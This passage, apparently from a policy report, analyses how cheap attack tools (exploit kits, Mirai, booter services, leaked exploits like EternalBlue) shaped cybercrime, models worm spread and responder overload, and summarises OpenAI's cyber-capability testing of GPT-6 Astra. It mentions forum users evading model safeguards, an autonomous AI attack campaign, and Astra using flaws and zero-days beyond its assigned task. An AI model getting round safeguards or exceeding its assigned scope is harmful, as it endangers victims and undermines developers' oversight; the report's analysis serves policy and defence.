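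Comparing the number of attacks before and after each release does not show whether the release caused more attacks, because toolkit developers tend to choose widespread, easily exploited flaws that attackers would probably have chosen anyway. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* examines a closely related issue, the effect of publishing a flaw straight away instead of telling the software's maker first. It uses security alerts from 960 clients of a US security company. Attacks on the immediately published flaws began sooner and reached slightly more systems, but there were slightly fewer attacks in total. Publication may also have helped defenders respond faster.

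Criminals have also heavily used Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that lets security testers imitate an intruder inside a network. Illicit copies circulated for years, so criminals didn't need to buy it. In 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft and the program's owner, Fortra, to disrupt servers running such copies, and in 2024 an international police operation took hundreds more offline. The number of servers taken down doesn't show how many break-ins this prevented, since an intruder can switch to another tool.

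### Exploits for rent

An exploit kit is a package of exploits for web browsers and their add-ons. When someone visits a malicious page, the kit detects what software they are running and tries a matching exploit. If they have not installed the relevant patch, the kit can install whatever program its customer has chosen.

*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes how exploits became a service. A kit called Blackhole rented for $500 a month on a server that its author set up, supported and kept up to date. Criminals could also buy a licence for a rival kit, Phoenix, which cost $400 in 2009 and $2,200 by 2012. Commoditisation saves attackers money even when the price of a kit rises, because the alternative is to find and build the exploits themselves.

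Blackhole's customers could also buy visitors from traffic dealers, who paid website owners between $0.80 and $3 per thousand visits. Screenshots from Blackhole's control panel suggested that 9–14% of visits led to an infection. At those rates, a criminal who rented Blackhole for a month and sent it a million visitors would have infected 90,000 to 140,000 computers for $1,300 to $3,500, or 1 to 4 cents each. The true cost was higher because the dealers charged more than they paid.

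Grier and colleagues analysed 77,000 malicious web addresses in the spring of 2012. The Blackhole exploit kit accounted for 29% of them, and exploit kits together were spreading at least 32 families of malware, including programs that stole passwords or sold fake antivirus protection. So a few suppliers served a large part of the criminal market. The data cover only a few months, though, and don't show how many of these infections would have happened without the kits.

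The web addresses that hosted the kits' exploits lasted a median of only 2.5 hours, partly because Google warned people away from dangerous pages. But Blackhole's author registered new addresses for customers, so they hardly had to deal with defenders themselves. Thousands of people still reached the exploits through popular websites that criminals had hijacked.

The income from these cheap attacks also paid for more advanced ones. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reported that Blackhole's author had earned so much renting it out that he was buying custom exploits for a more expensive kit, which he shared with far fewer people. That kit appeared to be behind a wave of increasingly destructive extortion. A rule that ignored cheap, known attacks would not have covered the source of the money for the newer exploits.

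### When Mirai became free

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. The operator can use it for a denial-of-service attack, which sends a website so much traffic at once that the site becomes unreachable. In August 2016 a new botnet, Mirai, began to spread through home routers, cameras and video recorders. It tried to log in with usernames and passwords from a list of 62 common pairs, many of them factory settings.

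*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced the botnet's growth using several sources, including a large block of unused internet addresses that Mirai's scans kept hitting. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September 2016. On 30 September its author published the code on HackForums, a large hacking forum, making one of the most powerful attack tools of the time available for free.

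Many people adopted Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, though some groups may have had the same operator. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) reports that by May 2018 researchers had collected more than 32,000 samples of the software and detected over 1,000 control servers.

Releasing the code gave more people control of botnets, but the number of infected devices did not jump. The new operators were mostly competing for the same badly protected devices, and Mirai removed rival software from any device it took over. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* points out that very few of the new operators built a botnet big enough to take down a major website. The botnets grew much bigger only after someone added an exploit for a flaw in home routers, which brought the total to 600,000 infected devices in late November. Deutsche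 Telekom, a German internet provider, soon patched its customers' routers, and by the end of February 2017 the total had fallen to about 100,000.

The effect of publication on the number of attacks is harder to determine. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks between 27 September and the end of February, but their records start only three days before the code came out, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

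A few incidents caused most of the visible damage. Mirai's record-breaking attacks on the Krebs on Security blog and the hosting company OVH happened before its code was published, when only the original operators had it. Three weeks after publication, a different Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and many other sites unreachable for many users. Bursztein believes the attackers' real target was gaming services. A Liberian internet provider paid another operator $10,000 to attack its competitor Lonestar, which suffered 616 attacks, more than any other Mirai victim.

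The Lonestar attacker also accidentally caused the outage at Deutsche Telekom. His version of Mirai was meant to take control of customers' routers quietly, but a bug knocked 900,000 of them offline. A forecast based on the average Mirai attack would have missed both this outage and the one at Dyn. Each extra operator probably added little to the total number of infected devices, but was one more person who could make a mistake like that.

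### Denial of service for $20 a month

Even with free code, someone has to set up a botnet and keep it running. Websites called "booters" spare their customers this work by carrying out denial-of-service attacks for a subscription. According to *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, a customer could order unlimited ten-minute attacks for a month for about $20. These attacks are enough to cut off a home internet connection, a school or a poorly defended business.

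A booter service can greatly extend one person's reach. A 19-year-old sentenced by a British court in 2017 had carried out 594 attacks himself, while his booter, Titaniumstresser, had reportedly been used for 1.7 million, almost 3,000 times as many. Most booter attacks do little damage individually. In one study, 89% of American victims and 98% of British ones were home users, and more than half the attacks lasted less than five minutes.

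The market is unusually well measured, so it is the best test of whether disrupting suppliers works. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used five years of records from decoy machines that attackers had tried to use to amplify their traffic. For June 2016 to April 2019, they fitted a statistical model of the number of attacks that allowed for the seasons and a long-term rise of about 1% a week, which compounds to roughly two thirds a year. They then compared the periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions with the dates of police actions and other events.

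The last column of the table multiplies the size of each fall by its length. For example, a 30% fall that lasts ten weeks prevents three weeks' worth of attacks.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Length | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
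| Police shut down Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Webstresser was the biggest booter at the time, but closing it achieved little because customers could switch to others. The researchers think the wider actions worked better because they made it hard to find any working booter. Booters had advertised on HackForums, and customers had compared them there. The FBI's operation closed two of the three biggest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. One of the closed booters was back under a similar name by March. The researchers are more doubtful about the effect of the Mirai sentencing, because it varied a lot between countries and other events may have disrupted the market at the time.

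Even the most effective of these actions prevented less than a month's worth of attacks. Attacks on the Netherlands also more than doubled after the Webstresser operation, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led it.

A much cheaper measure may have done more. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that booter attacks are illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while the number on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain did not resume until a few months after the campaign ended. Collier and colleagues infer that the growth had come from new customers, many of whom thought booters were more or less legal. This compares only two countries, so something else may have contributed, but it suggests that price was not the only thing keeping people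 from buying attacks.

Police have found the effect hard to repeat. After a larger operation in December 2022, attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*. Another wave of closures in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect, and the two leading booters survived both operations.

### How much did skill matter?

Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, studied forum posts and interviews with people who ran booters, and found that the job mostly resembled ordinary office IT: running servers, fixing bugs and answering customers' questions. The tedium leads to burnout, and some services close because of it. Collier and colleagues think the usual explanation for such markets leaves out most of this work. In that explanation, a few experts write tools for a crowd of beginners,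 and crime goes up because each new tool removes a skill barrier.

They argue that selling a tool has rarely been enough to produce crime on a mass scale. A buyer has to find an honest seller in a community full of scammers, pay for the tool, get it to work and then turn the results into money. Crime has generally reached a mass scale only when someone ran the system themselves and rented it out. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring* adds that renters need almost no skill. For example, criminals began to offer Zeus, a program for stealing banking details, as a service after its source code leaked and nobody could make money by selling copies any more.

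Similarly, many ransomware developers now maintain the software and the payment site, while affiliates break into companies and hand over a share of each ransom. Affiliates can also buy access to companies from initial access brokers. Claimed attacks surged in 2025, but attackers made hardly any more money. Ransomware suppliers have also proved difficult to shut down. LockBit, one of the largest, was back online within a week after police seized its servers in February 2024.

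If maintenance and customer service hold criminals back more than skill does, a model that writes better exploits will change less than its test scores suggest. But Allodi, Massacci and Williams describe work-averse attackers who put off developing a new exploit for as long as an old one is profitable. In that case, the cost of exploits does limit attacks, at least on people who install their patches, and a fall to about $2,000 for a Windows exploit should encourage attackers to switch sooner. Both accounts can be right about different crimes. A booter needs reliable servers far more than new exploits, whereas an exploit kit loses its value as people patch the flaws it relies on.

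Long-run estimates show little sign that cheap tools caused a surge in cybercrime. Ross Anderson and colleagues estimated the cost of cybercrime in 2012 and again in 2019, and found many patterns fairly stable despite the rise of booters, Mirai and ransomware services in between. Payment fraud more than doubled in value but fell slightly as a share of all payments, because total payments grew even more. These findings are only partly reassuring, because people and companies spent heavily on defence throughout the period, and payment fraud often involves no hacking.

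### AI on the criminal forums

Researchers can now watch the same communities take up AI. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argue that "vibe coding" has changed little. They collected 97,895 forum threads that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025, sorted them by computer and read several thousand closely. They later extended the data to July 2026.

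Beginners gained little from the models because they had trouble telling when the code was wrong, and ready-made scripts were easier to use. Experienced programmers saved some time, mostly on ordinary software and often in their legitimate jobs. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability. Several sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick.

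AI spread fastest in schemes that already depended on automation and earned very little per attempt, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. Even there, its wide availability partly undermined the schemes. Some romance scammers complained that people had become more suspicious of automated messages, or had turned to chatbots for company instead. From January 2026, Claude became widely used for general programming in illegal businesses, as it did in legal ones. Because everyone had the same tool, it gave nobody much of an advantage, and forum members complained that prices for software work were falling and that nobody would pay for the programs they had made with AI.

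These researchers doubt that AI has yet made much difference to hacking and advise policymakers not to panic, but they strongly favour safeguards. From late 2024, forum members found it increasingly hard to get round the restrictions on mainstream models, and a method that worked usually lasted a few days or a week. Models that people could download and run themselves were slower and much less useful. The researchers conclude that restrictions can hold back mass misuse even when they are fairly easy to evade, because the extra effort makes it harder to run a criminal business at scale. This reasoning supports safeguards against cheap attacks.

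The researchers acknowledge a large gap in the study. It covers forums that anyone can join, and skilled groups may talk only in private. They argue that if AI had transformed hacking, sellers would be offering tools and guides on the forums by now. That was a reasonable expectation for booters and exploit kits, which people sold, but it is weaker for Cairn, the program behind the campaign that breached more than 100 companies. Cairn is free, and its user only has to give it a target and a goal. The data also end in July 2026, two months before that campaign began.

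### Where AI differs

Criminals have usually been slow to innovate. Hughes and colleagues note that new types of exploit rarely, if ever, come from the criminal underground, which has no research budget or outside investors. It adapts what universities, security companies and governments have developed, and many of its experiments fail before they grow. Blackhole's author bought the custom exploits for his more expensive kit. But people who use an AI model get the improvements its developer has paid for, often within months. OpenAI's models, for example, soon went from always failing on AISI's Zero Energy network to always succeeding. Forum data from even a year ago may therefore describe tools that hardly anyone would choose now.

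AI could also take over some of the dull work that has limited criminal services. Hughes and colleagues saw only early signs of this. The few discussions of AI agents on the forums were mainly about administration, maintenance and running fake accounts, and nobody was selling agents to manage botnets or booters. If agents do take over this work, one person might be able to run a service that used to wear out a whole team. Customers might not need the service at all if an agent could do the work for them.

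Police could close a booter because it was a criminal business with a website. The leading AI models come from legal companies, which can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. That gives defenders more control than they had over Blackhole. They don't have that control over a model that people have already downloaded. Such a model is more like Mirai's code after it was published in September 2016. Nobody could withdraw that code, and arresting its authors did not stop others from using it.

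Mirai's botnets shrank because the malware infected devices in only a few ways, which internet providers could block. Three networks in Colombia, Vietnam and Brazil together lost about 70,000 infected devices between September 2016 and February 2017. AI agents are harder to block this way because they can vary their approach between targets. Cairn's agents, for example, turned to a zero-day when known techniques failed against a university.

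## When do volume and speed become a systemic harm?

When a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, it cut people off from many websites it had not attacked. This was **systemic cyber harm**, meaning damage that spreads through shared software, suppliers or services and exceeds the sum of separate incidents.

A large total loss is not necessarily a systemic harm. Suppose that unrelated attacks cost 1,000 companies $2 million each over a year. The total is $2 billion, but each victim can hire specialists to repair its systems, and its customers can use a competitor in the meantime. If the same 1,000 companies lose their payment provider on one morning, their competitors are down too and there are too few specialists to help them all, so each company probably loses more.

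Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the risk that one event causes many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of making a $1 million claim. If the attacks are independent, it expects to pay $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $130 million. If all the claims instead depend on one shared supplier with a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The insurer can cover a doubling of independent attacks by doubling its premiums, but higher premiums help much less against a single failure that could bankrupt it before it has collected enough.

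### A leaked exploit

The best-known systemic attacks began with EternalBlue, a once-secret exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The US National Security Agency is widely believed to have developed the exploit. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, so anyone could attack unpatched machines for free.

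On 12 May criminals released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, infecting up to 10,000 an hour. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The attackers did not specifically target the National Health Service, but WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts. Five accident and emergency departments had to send patients elsewhere, and NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled.

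Only 34 of the 80 trusts were locked out of their devices. The other 46 were not classed as infected but reported disruption, in many cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. A count of successful attacks would therefore leave out more than half of the affected trusts. As far as the authorities know, no NHS organisation paid the ransom, so the criminals' income from the NHS would be an even worse measure of the harm.

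WannaCry used a known technique, and the NHS could have prevented most of the damage. Every infected organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, although the NHS's technology agency had sent critical alerts in March and April. Chance limited the harm. That evening a security researcher stopped WannaCry from locking more machines by activating a "kill-switch", a web address that it checked before locking each one.

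NotPetya followed in June. *Propagation of Cyberattacks through Firms' Supply Chains* describes it as a Russian military intelligence operation against Ukraine that entered companies through widely used tax software. It combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, an existing tool that collects passwords from a computer's memory. Those passwords let it reach patched machines too, so one unpatched computer could endanger a whole company network.

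Companies that NotPetya never infected also lost money. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that the disruption spread from the companies it hit to their customers, which amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Macchiavelli adds that the affected customers kept up investment and employment by using up cash and borrowing from their banks. They could not have borrowed if the attack had also stopped the banks from working.

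NotPetya, which Crosignani and colleagues call the most damaging cyberattack in history, caused more than $10 billion in total damage, according to a White House estimate. This is over ten times the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's rules for regulators, but far below the hundreds of billions that count as severe under its Preparedness Framework.

Both attacks are strong evidence that known techniques can cause systemic harm. They are weaker evidence about cheap attacks in general, because few exploits spread by themselves through software that almost everyone uses. The Windows exploits that Mythos Preview built for about $2,000 each would not have been enough for an attack like WannaCry, because they work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, while EternalBlue worked across a network. If models can build network exploits like EternalBlue from new patches at a similar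 price, attackers will no longer have to wait for one to leak.

### Faster than people can respond

WannaCry spread over hours, which gave one researcher time to find the kill-switch. Some earlier worms (programs that spread by themselves) left no such time. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled a worm that picks its targets at random. If *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and *K* is the number of victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start, the infected share grows at the rate

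d*a*/d*t* = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*).

The worm spreads exponentially at first because each newly infected machine attacks others. It slows once most of the vulnerable machines it finds are already infected. Going from 1% to 99% of vulnerable machines infected takes about 9.2/*K* hours, however many there are.

The model fitted Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft web servers in July 2001, with a *K* of about 1.8. At that rate, the worm would take about five hours to go from infecting 1% of vulnerable servers to infecting 99%. Code Red switched itself off that night and started again on 1 August with a *K* of about 0.7, at which the same growth takes 13 hours. Staniford and colleagues inferred that administrators had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between. Each patched server gave the owners of unpatched ones a little more time, because the worm needed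 longer to find its next vulnerable server.

The researchers warned that a worm could spread much faster if its author prepared a list of vulnerable machines in advance. It might then infect most of them within minutes, or within tens of seconds if the list was complete, too fast for anyone to intervene.

In January 2003 a worm called Slammer came close to this without any list. It attacked Microsoft's database software through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier. Code Red had to wait for each target to reply, but Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and could send out copies as fast as the victim's internet connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a longer study by the same researchers, gives a doubling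 time of 37 minutes for Code Red.

Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. Reaching that number from a single machine requires about 16 doublings, which would take ten hours at Code Red's pace and a little over two minutes at Slammer's. Slammer slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic clogged the networks, but it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

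Many network operators quickly began blocking Slammer's traffic, within an hour, but this was far too late to stop the spread. Blocking was also unusually easy because Slammer was simple to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. If it had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm. Slammer carried no destructive code, but the congestion it caused was enough to disrupt Bank of America cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre near Seattle.

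*The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) simulated a version of Slammer that started with a complete list of targets. The simulated worm reached 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds. Such a list would be hard to compile, so the result is closer to a physical limit than a forecast.

None of these worms needed AI, and AI could hardly make Slammer spread faster. AI agents are slow by comparison. Cairn's agents took about 23 hours for each successful break-in, though many ran at once. AI matters more before the attack spreads, in the time between the release of a patch and the first working exploit.

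Suppose a company's software needs one serious patch a week, and the company takes 14 days to install each one. If attackers need a month to write an exploit, the company always finishes first. If they need only a day, each flaw leaves the company exposed for 13 days, and on an average day attackers could use almost two different flaws. The company is then always exposed to these attacks, even though it patches as quickly as before. Mythos Preview has already written some exploits within hours, so companies that patch slowly could soon be in this position.

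Intruders are also moving faster once inside a network. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike. In 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to others, well below the previous year's figure. These figures cover only one company's cases and don't establish how much of the change is due to AI. But whatever the cause, a security team that needs an hour to investigate an alarm will often be too late to stop intruders from spreading.

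### When responders fall behind

Attacks can also become systemic without any shared flaw if the victims depend on the same people for help. Consider a team that can handle 100 incidents a week. If *m* is the number it can handle and *n* is the number that arrive, the average time from the report of an incident to its resolution is

1/(*m* − *n*) weeks.

This formula assumes that incidents arrive independently and at random, that the time needed for each follows an exponential distribution, and that the team works around the clock, handling one case at a time in order of arrival.

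| Incidents per week | Average time to resolve a case | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4 hours | 1 |
| 80 | 8.4 hours | 4 |
| 95 | 1.4 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps rising | Grows by about 10 a week |

When incidents rise from 80 to 99 a week, the workload grows by less than a quarter, but the average time becomes 20 times longer. At 80 the team can catch up after a bad day, but at 99 it has almost no spare time, so the effects can last for months.

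Delays can then create more work, because an intruder who is still inside can go on to attack the victim's customers. Suppose one case in ten leads to another. If 95 new incidents arrive each week, the total is 95/0.9, or about 106 a week, and the team can no longer keep up. The original attacks were ordinary and unconnected, but together they do more harm than they would have done separately.

A flaw shared by many systems makes the problem worse because it brings many incidents at once. If a security team can handle 100 incidents a week and normally gets 80, a worm that adds 300 in a single day creates a backlog that takes about 15 weeks to clear.

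Real teams deal with the most urgent cases first rather than taking them in order, and may never look at the rest. An overloaded team could still respond quickly to hospitals while small firms wait indefinitely. There are also many teams, and they can lend each other staff. The exact figures in the table matter less than the pattern of delays growing slowly until there is little spare capacity, and then very quickly.

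The NHS had this kind of trouble during WannaCry even though the attack lasted less than a day. The Department of Health had a plan for such an incident but had not tested it locally. The National Audit Office reports that trusts notified different bodies of the attack, including the local police. Many could not use email, so staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones. People worked overtime through the weekend to prevent a second wave on Monday.

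The queue of patches to install is also getting longer. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) counted about ten newly published critical vulnerabilities a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day from April to mid-May 2026. A company that uses one in a hundred of the affected products would go from one critical patch every ten days to about one every five. The researchers caution that the count also reflects the growth of the software industry and of security research. Much of the rise may be good in the long run, since a published flaw can be fixed, but companies still have to install the patches.

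### Contagion between banks

Banks have to pay each other all day, so trouble at one can quickly affect the rest. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) uses records of payments between American banks to simulate an attack that stops a bank from sending money for a day but not from receiving it, so other banks' money builds up there. It counts a bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day are well below their usual level.

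An attack on one of the five most active banks would impair only 6% of other institutions on average, but those institutions hold 38% of the remaining banks' assets. An attack on a technology supplier that several large and medium-sized banks share would impair banks with 60% of assets. The average shortage of money would grow from $122 billion after one day to about $1 trillion if the attack lasted five days, so the speed of recovery is very important.

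Cheap attacks are more likely to succeed against small banks than against the largest ones, so the researchers' reverse test is especially relevant. They looked for groups of small banks whose failure to pay would impair at least one of the largest banks. Such a group existed on 9% of days among domestic banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and on 40% of days when the limit was $50 billion. Including foreign banks' US branches with under $10 billion in assets with the small domestic banks raised the figure to 72%.

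These results suggest that attacks on small institutions can harm the financial system, though they do not show that an attack on a few random small banks would bring down a giant one. The attacker would have to hit the right group on the right day and stop all of its payments at the same time. The main simulation also leaves out any rescue, but the Federal Reserve could lend to banks that run short. Hundreds of AI agents might let an attacker hit dozens of banks in one morning, which someone with limited staff probably could not do.

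In the IMF paper, Adrian and colleagues think the main danger to financial stability comes less from new types of attack than from cheaper, faster and more numerous attacks on technology that many institutions share. Their examples of operational trouble spilling over into financial markets are a 2025 outage in the euro area's payment services and a 2023 fault at the Bank of England. Neither was a cyberattack, so they show that such spillovers can happen but not that attackers can easily cause them. As noted earlier, criminals also tend to avoid systems that a whole industry shares.

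Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) warns that if vulnerabilities remain open across large parts of the network, attacks could spread to the entire global system. It suggests organising a response through the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries. According to Adrian and colleagues, the Board's plans for 2026 include reviewing countries' cyber resilience and updating its own principles. Aldasoro and colleagues think the costs may favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. But they expect the effect on systemic risk to depend on who gets the best models, who can afford to run them and what those people want.

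Downtime may cost the financial sector more than stolen data. Chang and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that business interruptions caused most of the losses in their attack scenarios. If downtime does cost more, an attacker who can shut down many firms at once is more dangerous to the financial system than one who quietly copies their records, even if the copying takes a more advanced method.

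### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They warned that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and urged organisations to prepare so that breaches would not grow into major operational and financial crises.

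Most of the statement's advice is about known weaknesses, although it also mentions zero-days. The agencies recommend installing patches faster, replacing unsupported systems, restricting access and disconnecting whatever doesn't need to be online. They acknowledge that none of this is new. These measures would have stopped much of WannaCry. The agencies' priorities therefore fit the view that AI is dangerous partly because it makes old attacks faster and more common.

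The statement is limited evidence of systemic harm, though. It contains no probabilities or estimates of damage, and CyberScoop, a news site, noted that the statement cites no specific classified sources for its conclusion. The agencies may well know things they cannot publish, but they also want company directors to act, which gives them a reason to use urgent language.

### Many attacks may stay separate

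Most cheap attacks have not been systemic. The campaign that breached more than 100 companies in the autumn of 2026 seems to have left their competitors and customers largely unaffected. Most booter attacks disconnect a single household for a few minutes. If AI makes attacks like these ten times as common, the total harm could rise a great deal while the system as a whole keeps working. That added harm may still be a good reason for safeguards, but presenting it as a risk of collapse would be misleading.

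Small targets can still be important. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum, points to small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which automation may make worth attacking. A small water company may be worth little to a criminal, but the people it serves have no other supplier.

Better defence could prevent overload even if attacks increase. Meserole expects AI to help write and test patches, sort through alarms and respond to incidents. In the queue example, with 99 incidents a week, a tool that raises the team's capacity from 100 to 110 a week cuts the average time an incident stays open from a week to 15 hours. If AI doubles both the team's capacity, from 100 to 200, and the number of incidents, from 80 to 160, the average time falls by half, to about four hours.

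Automated patching could be just as effective against fast exploits. The company that took 14 days to install each patch would be safe again if it took only a few hours. Firefox's developers fixed six times as many security flaws a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, so the supply of patches has already grown. Installing them is harder, because industrial equipment and hospital systems can't always restart at short notice. Some old systems no longer get patches at all.

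Automatic updates create another shared dependency. NotPetya's first victims received it through an update to their tax software. A company that installs every update immediately is better protected against n-days but more exposed to an attack on the supplier. It therefore needs to be able to check updates and recover from a bad one.

Companies may also spend less on defence than the system as a whole needs. As Aldasoro and colleagues explain, a company that finds a flaw in widely shared software gets only part of the benefit, because everyone else who uses the software becomes safer too. The same is true of patching: each server patched against the Code Red worm slowed its spread to others. AI makes defence cheaper, but companies still have this reason to leave the work to others.

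### Signs of strain

The number of attacks is a poor warning sign because a system with plenty of spare capacity can absorb a large increase, while one near its limit may fail after a small one. Response times are a better sign. In the queue example, a rise from 95 to 99 incidents a week would be hard to tell from ordinary variation, but the average time to resolve a case would eventually grow fivefold. A backlog that keeps growing even in quiet weeks is more alarming, because that is when the team should be catching up.

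Regulators can usefully compare the time attackers need to produce an exploit with the time most organisations need to install the patch. If attackers are faster and nearly everyone uses the software, a single flaw can expose many organisations at once. Regulators can also check how many important organisations rely on the same supplier, and whether they could work without it for a few days. Adrian and colleagues report that this kind of monitoring is still at an early stage, with few standard measures.

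After an incident, investigators can count the organisations that were disrupted without being attacked. In England's NHS, more trusts were disrupted this way than were locked out. If their share of all affected organisations rises from one incident to the next, the victims are becoming more dependent on each other, even if the number of break-ins stays the same.

Insurers may notice the change before anyone else. If they charge more to cover ordinary break-ins, they expect more claims. If they start to exclude or cap losses from a single event that hits many customers, they are worried about having to pay many claims at once.

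## What counts as a new kind of attack, and can AI carry one out?

EternalBlue was a zero-day until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, so anyone who used it before then was carrying out a novel attack. But the flaw was a memory-handling mistake, broadly similar to the one that let Slammer spread in 2003, and defenders had known about such mistakes for decades. A rule that makes safeguards depend on novelty therefore has to specify whether an attack counts as novel when it exploits a new flaw of a known type.

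### Four levels

| What is new | Example from before AI |
|---|---|
| A flaw of a familiar type | EternalBlue, which exploited one more memory mistake in Windows |
| A chain of flaws, none of which is enough alone | Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that combined several unknown Windows flaws |
| A class of attack | Spectre (2018), which steals secrets through the way processors guess ahead to save time |
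| A strategy | Ransomware groups' decision, around 2019, to steal files before locking them and threaten to publish them |

Attackers can reach the higher of these levels without first reaching the lower ones. The ransomware groups needed no new flaw, because their strategy used only known techniques, in a more profitable order.

An attack can be new to the attacker or to defenders but already known to others. Before 2017, for example, EternalBlue would have been new to Microsoft but presumably not to the National Security Agency. Some defenders also learn of a flaw before others do, as when a software maker knows about it weeks before a hospital that uses the software.

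The label "zero-day" guarantees novelty only at the first level. It doesn't show how hard the flaw was to find or how much damage it could do. For example, the zero-day that Cairn's agents found in a medical imaging program was in the handling of uploaded files, a familiar source of mistakes.

### How OpenAI tested Astra

To reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, a model must by itself either develop zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical systems or carry out novel strategies against hardened targets. The first condition concerns new flaws and exploit chains in well-defended systems, and the second concerns new strategies. A model could meet either without inventing a new class of attack.

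On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence for the firmer finding on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold.

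OpenAI first gave Astra 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. Astra earned full marks on all 41, with five attempts at each. The score may be inflated because Astra had probably seen some of these flaws during training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead.

The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the engine much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks, though the task was to exploit known flaws.

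A third test, Sandbox Bench, measured directly whether AI can find new flaws. It has 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally, such as programs that read files or filter network traffic. All but one of their flaws are zero-days. Astra broke into ten of the targets and Sol into one.

For the last part of the evaluation, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and asked it to find unknown flaws and break in. The experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Up to 64 copies of the model could work at once.

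Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the security features in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's rights into full control. With 64 copies working at once, the 41 hours spent on the browser could represent more than 2,600 hours of machine work.

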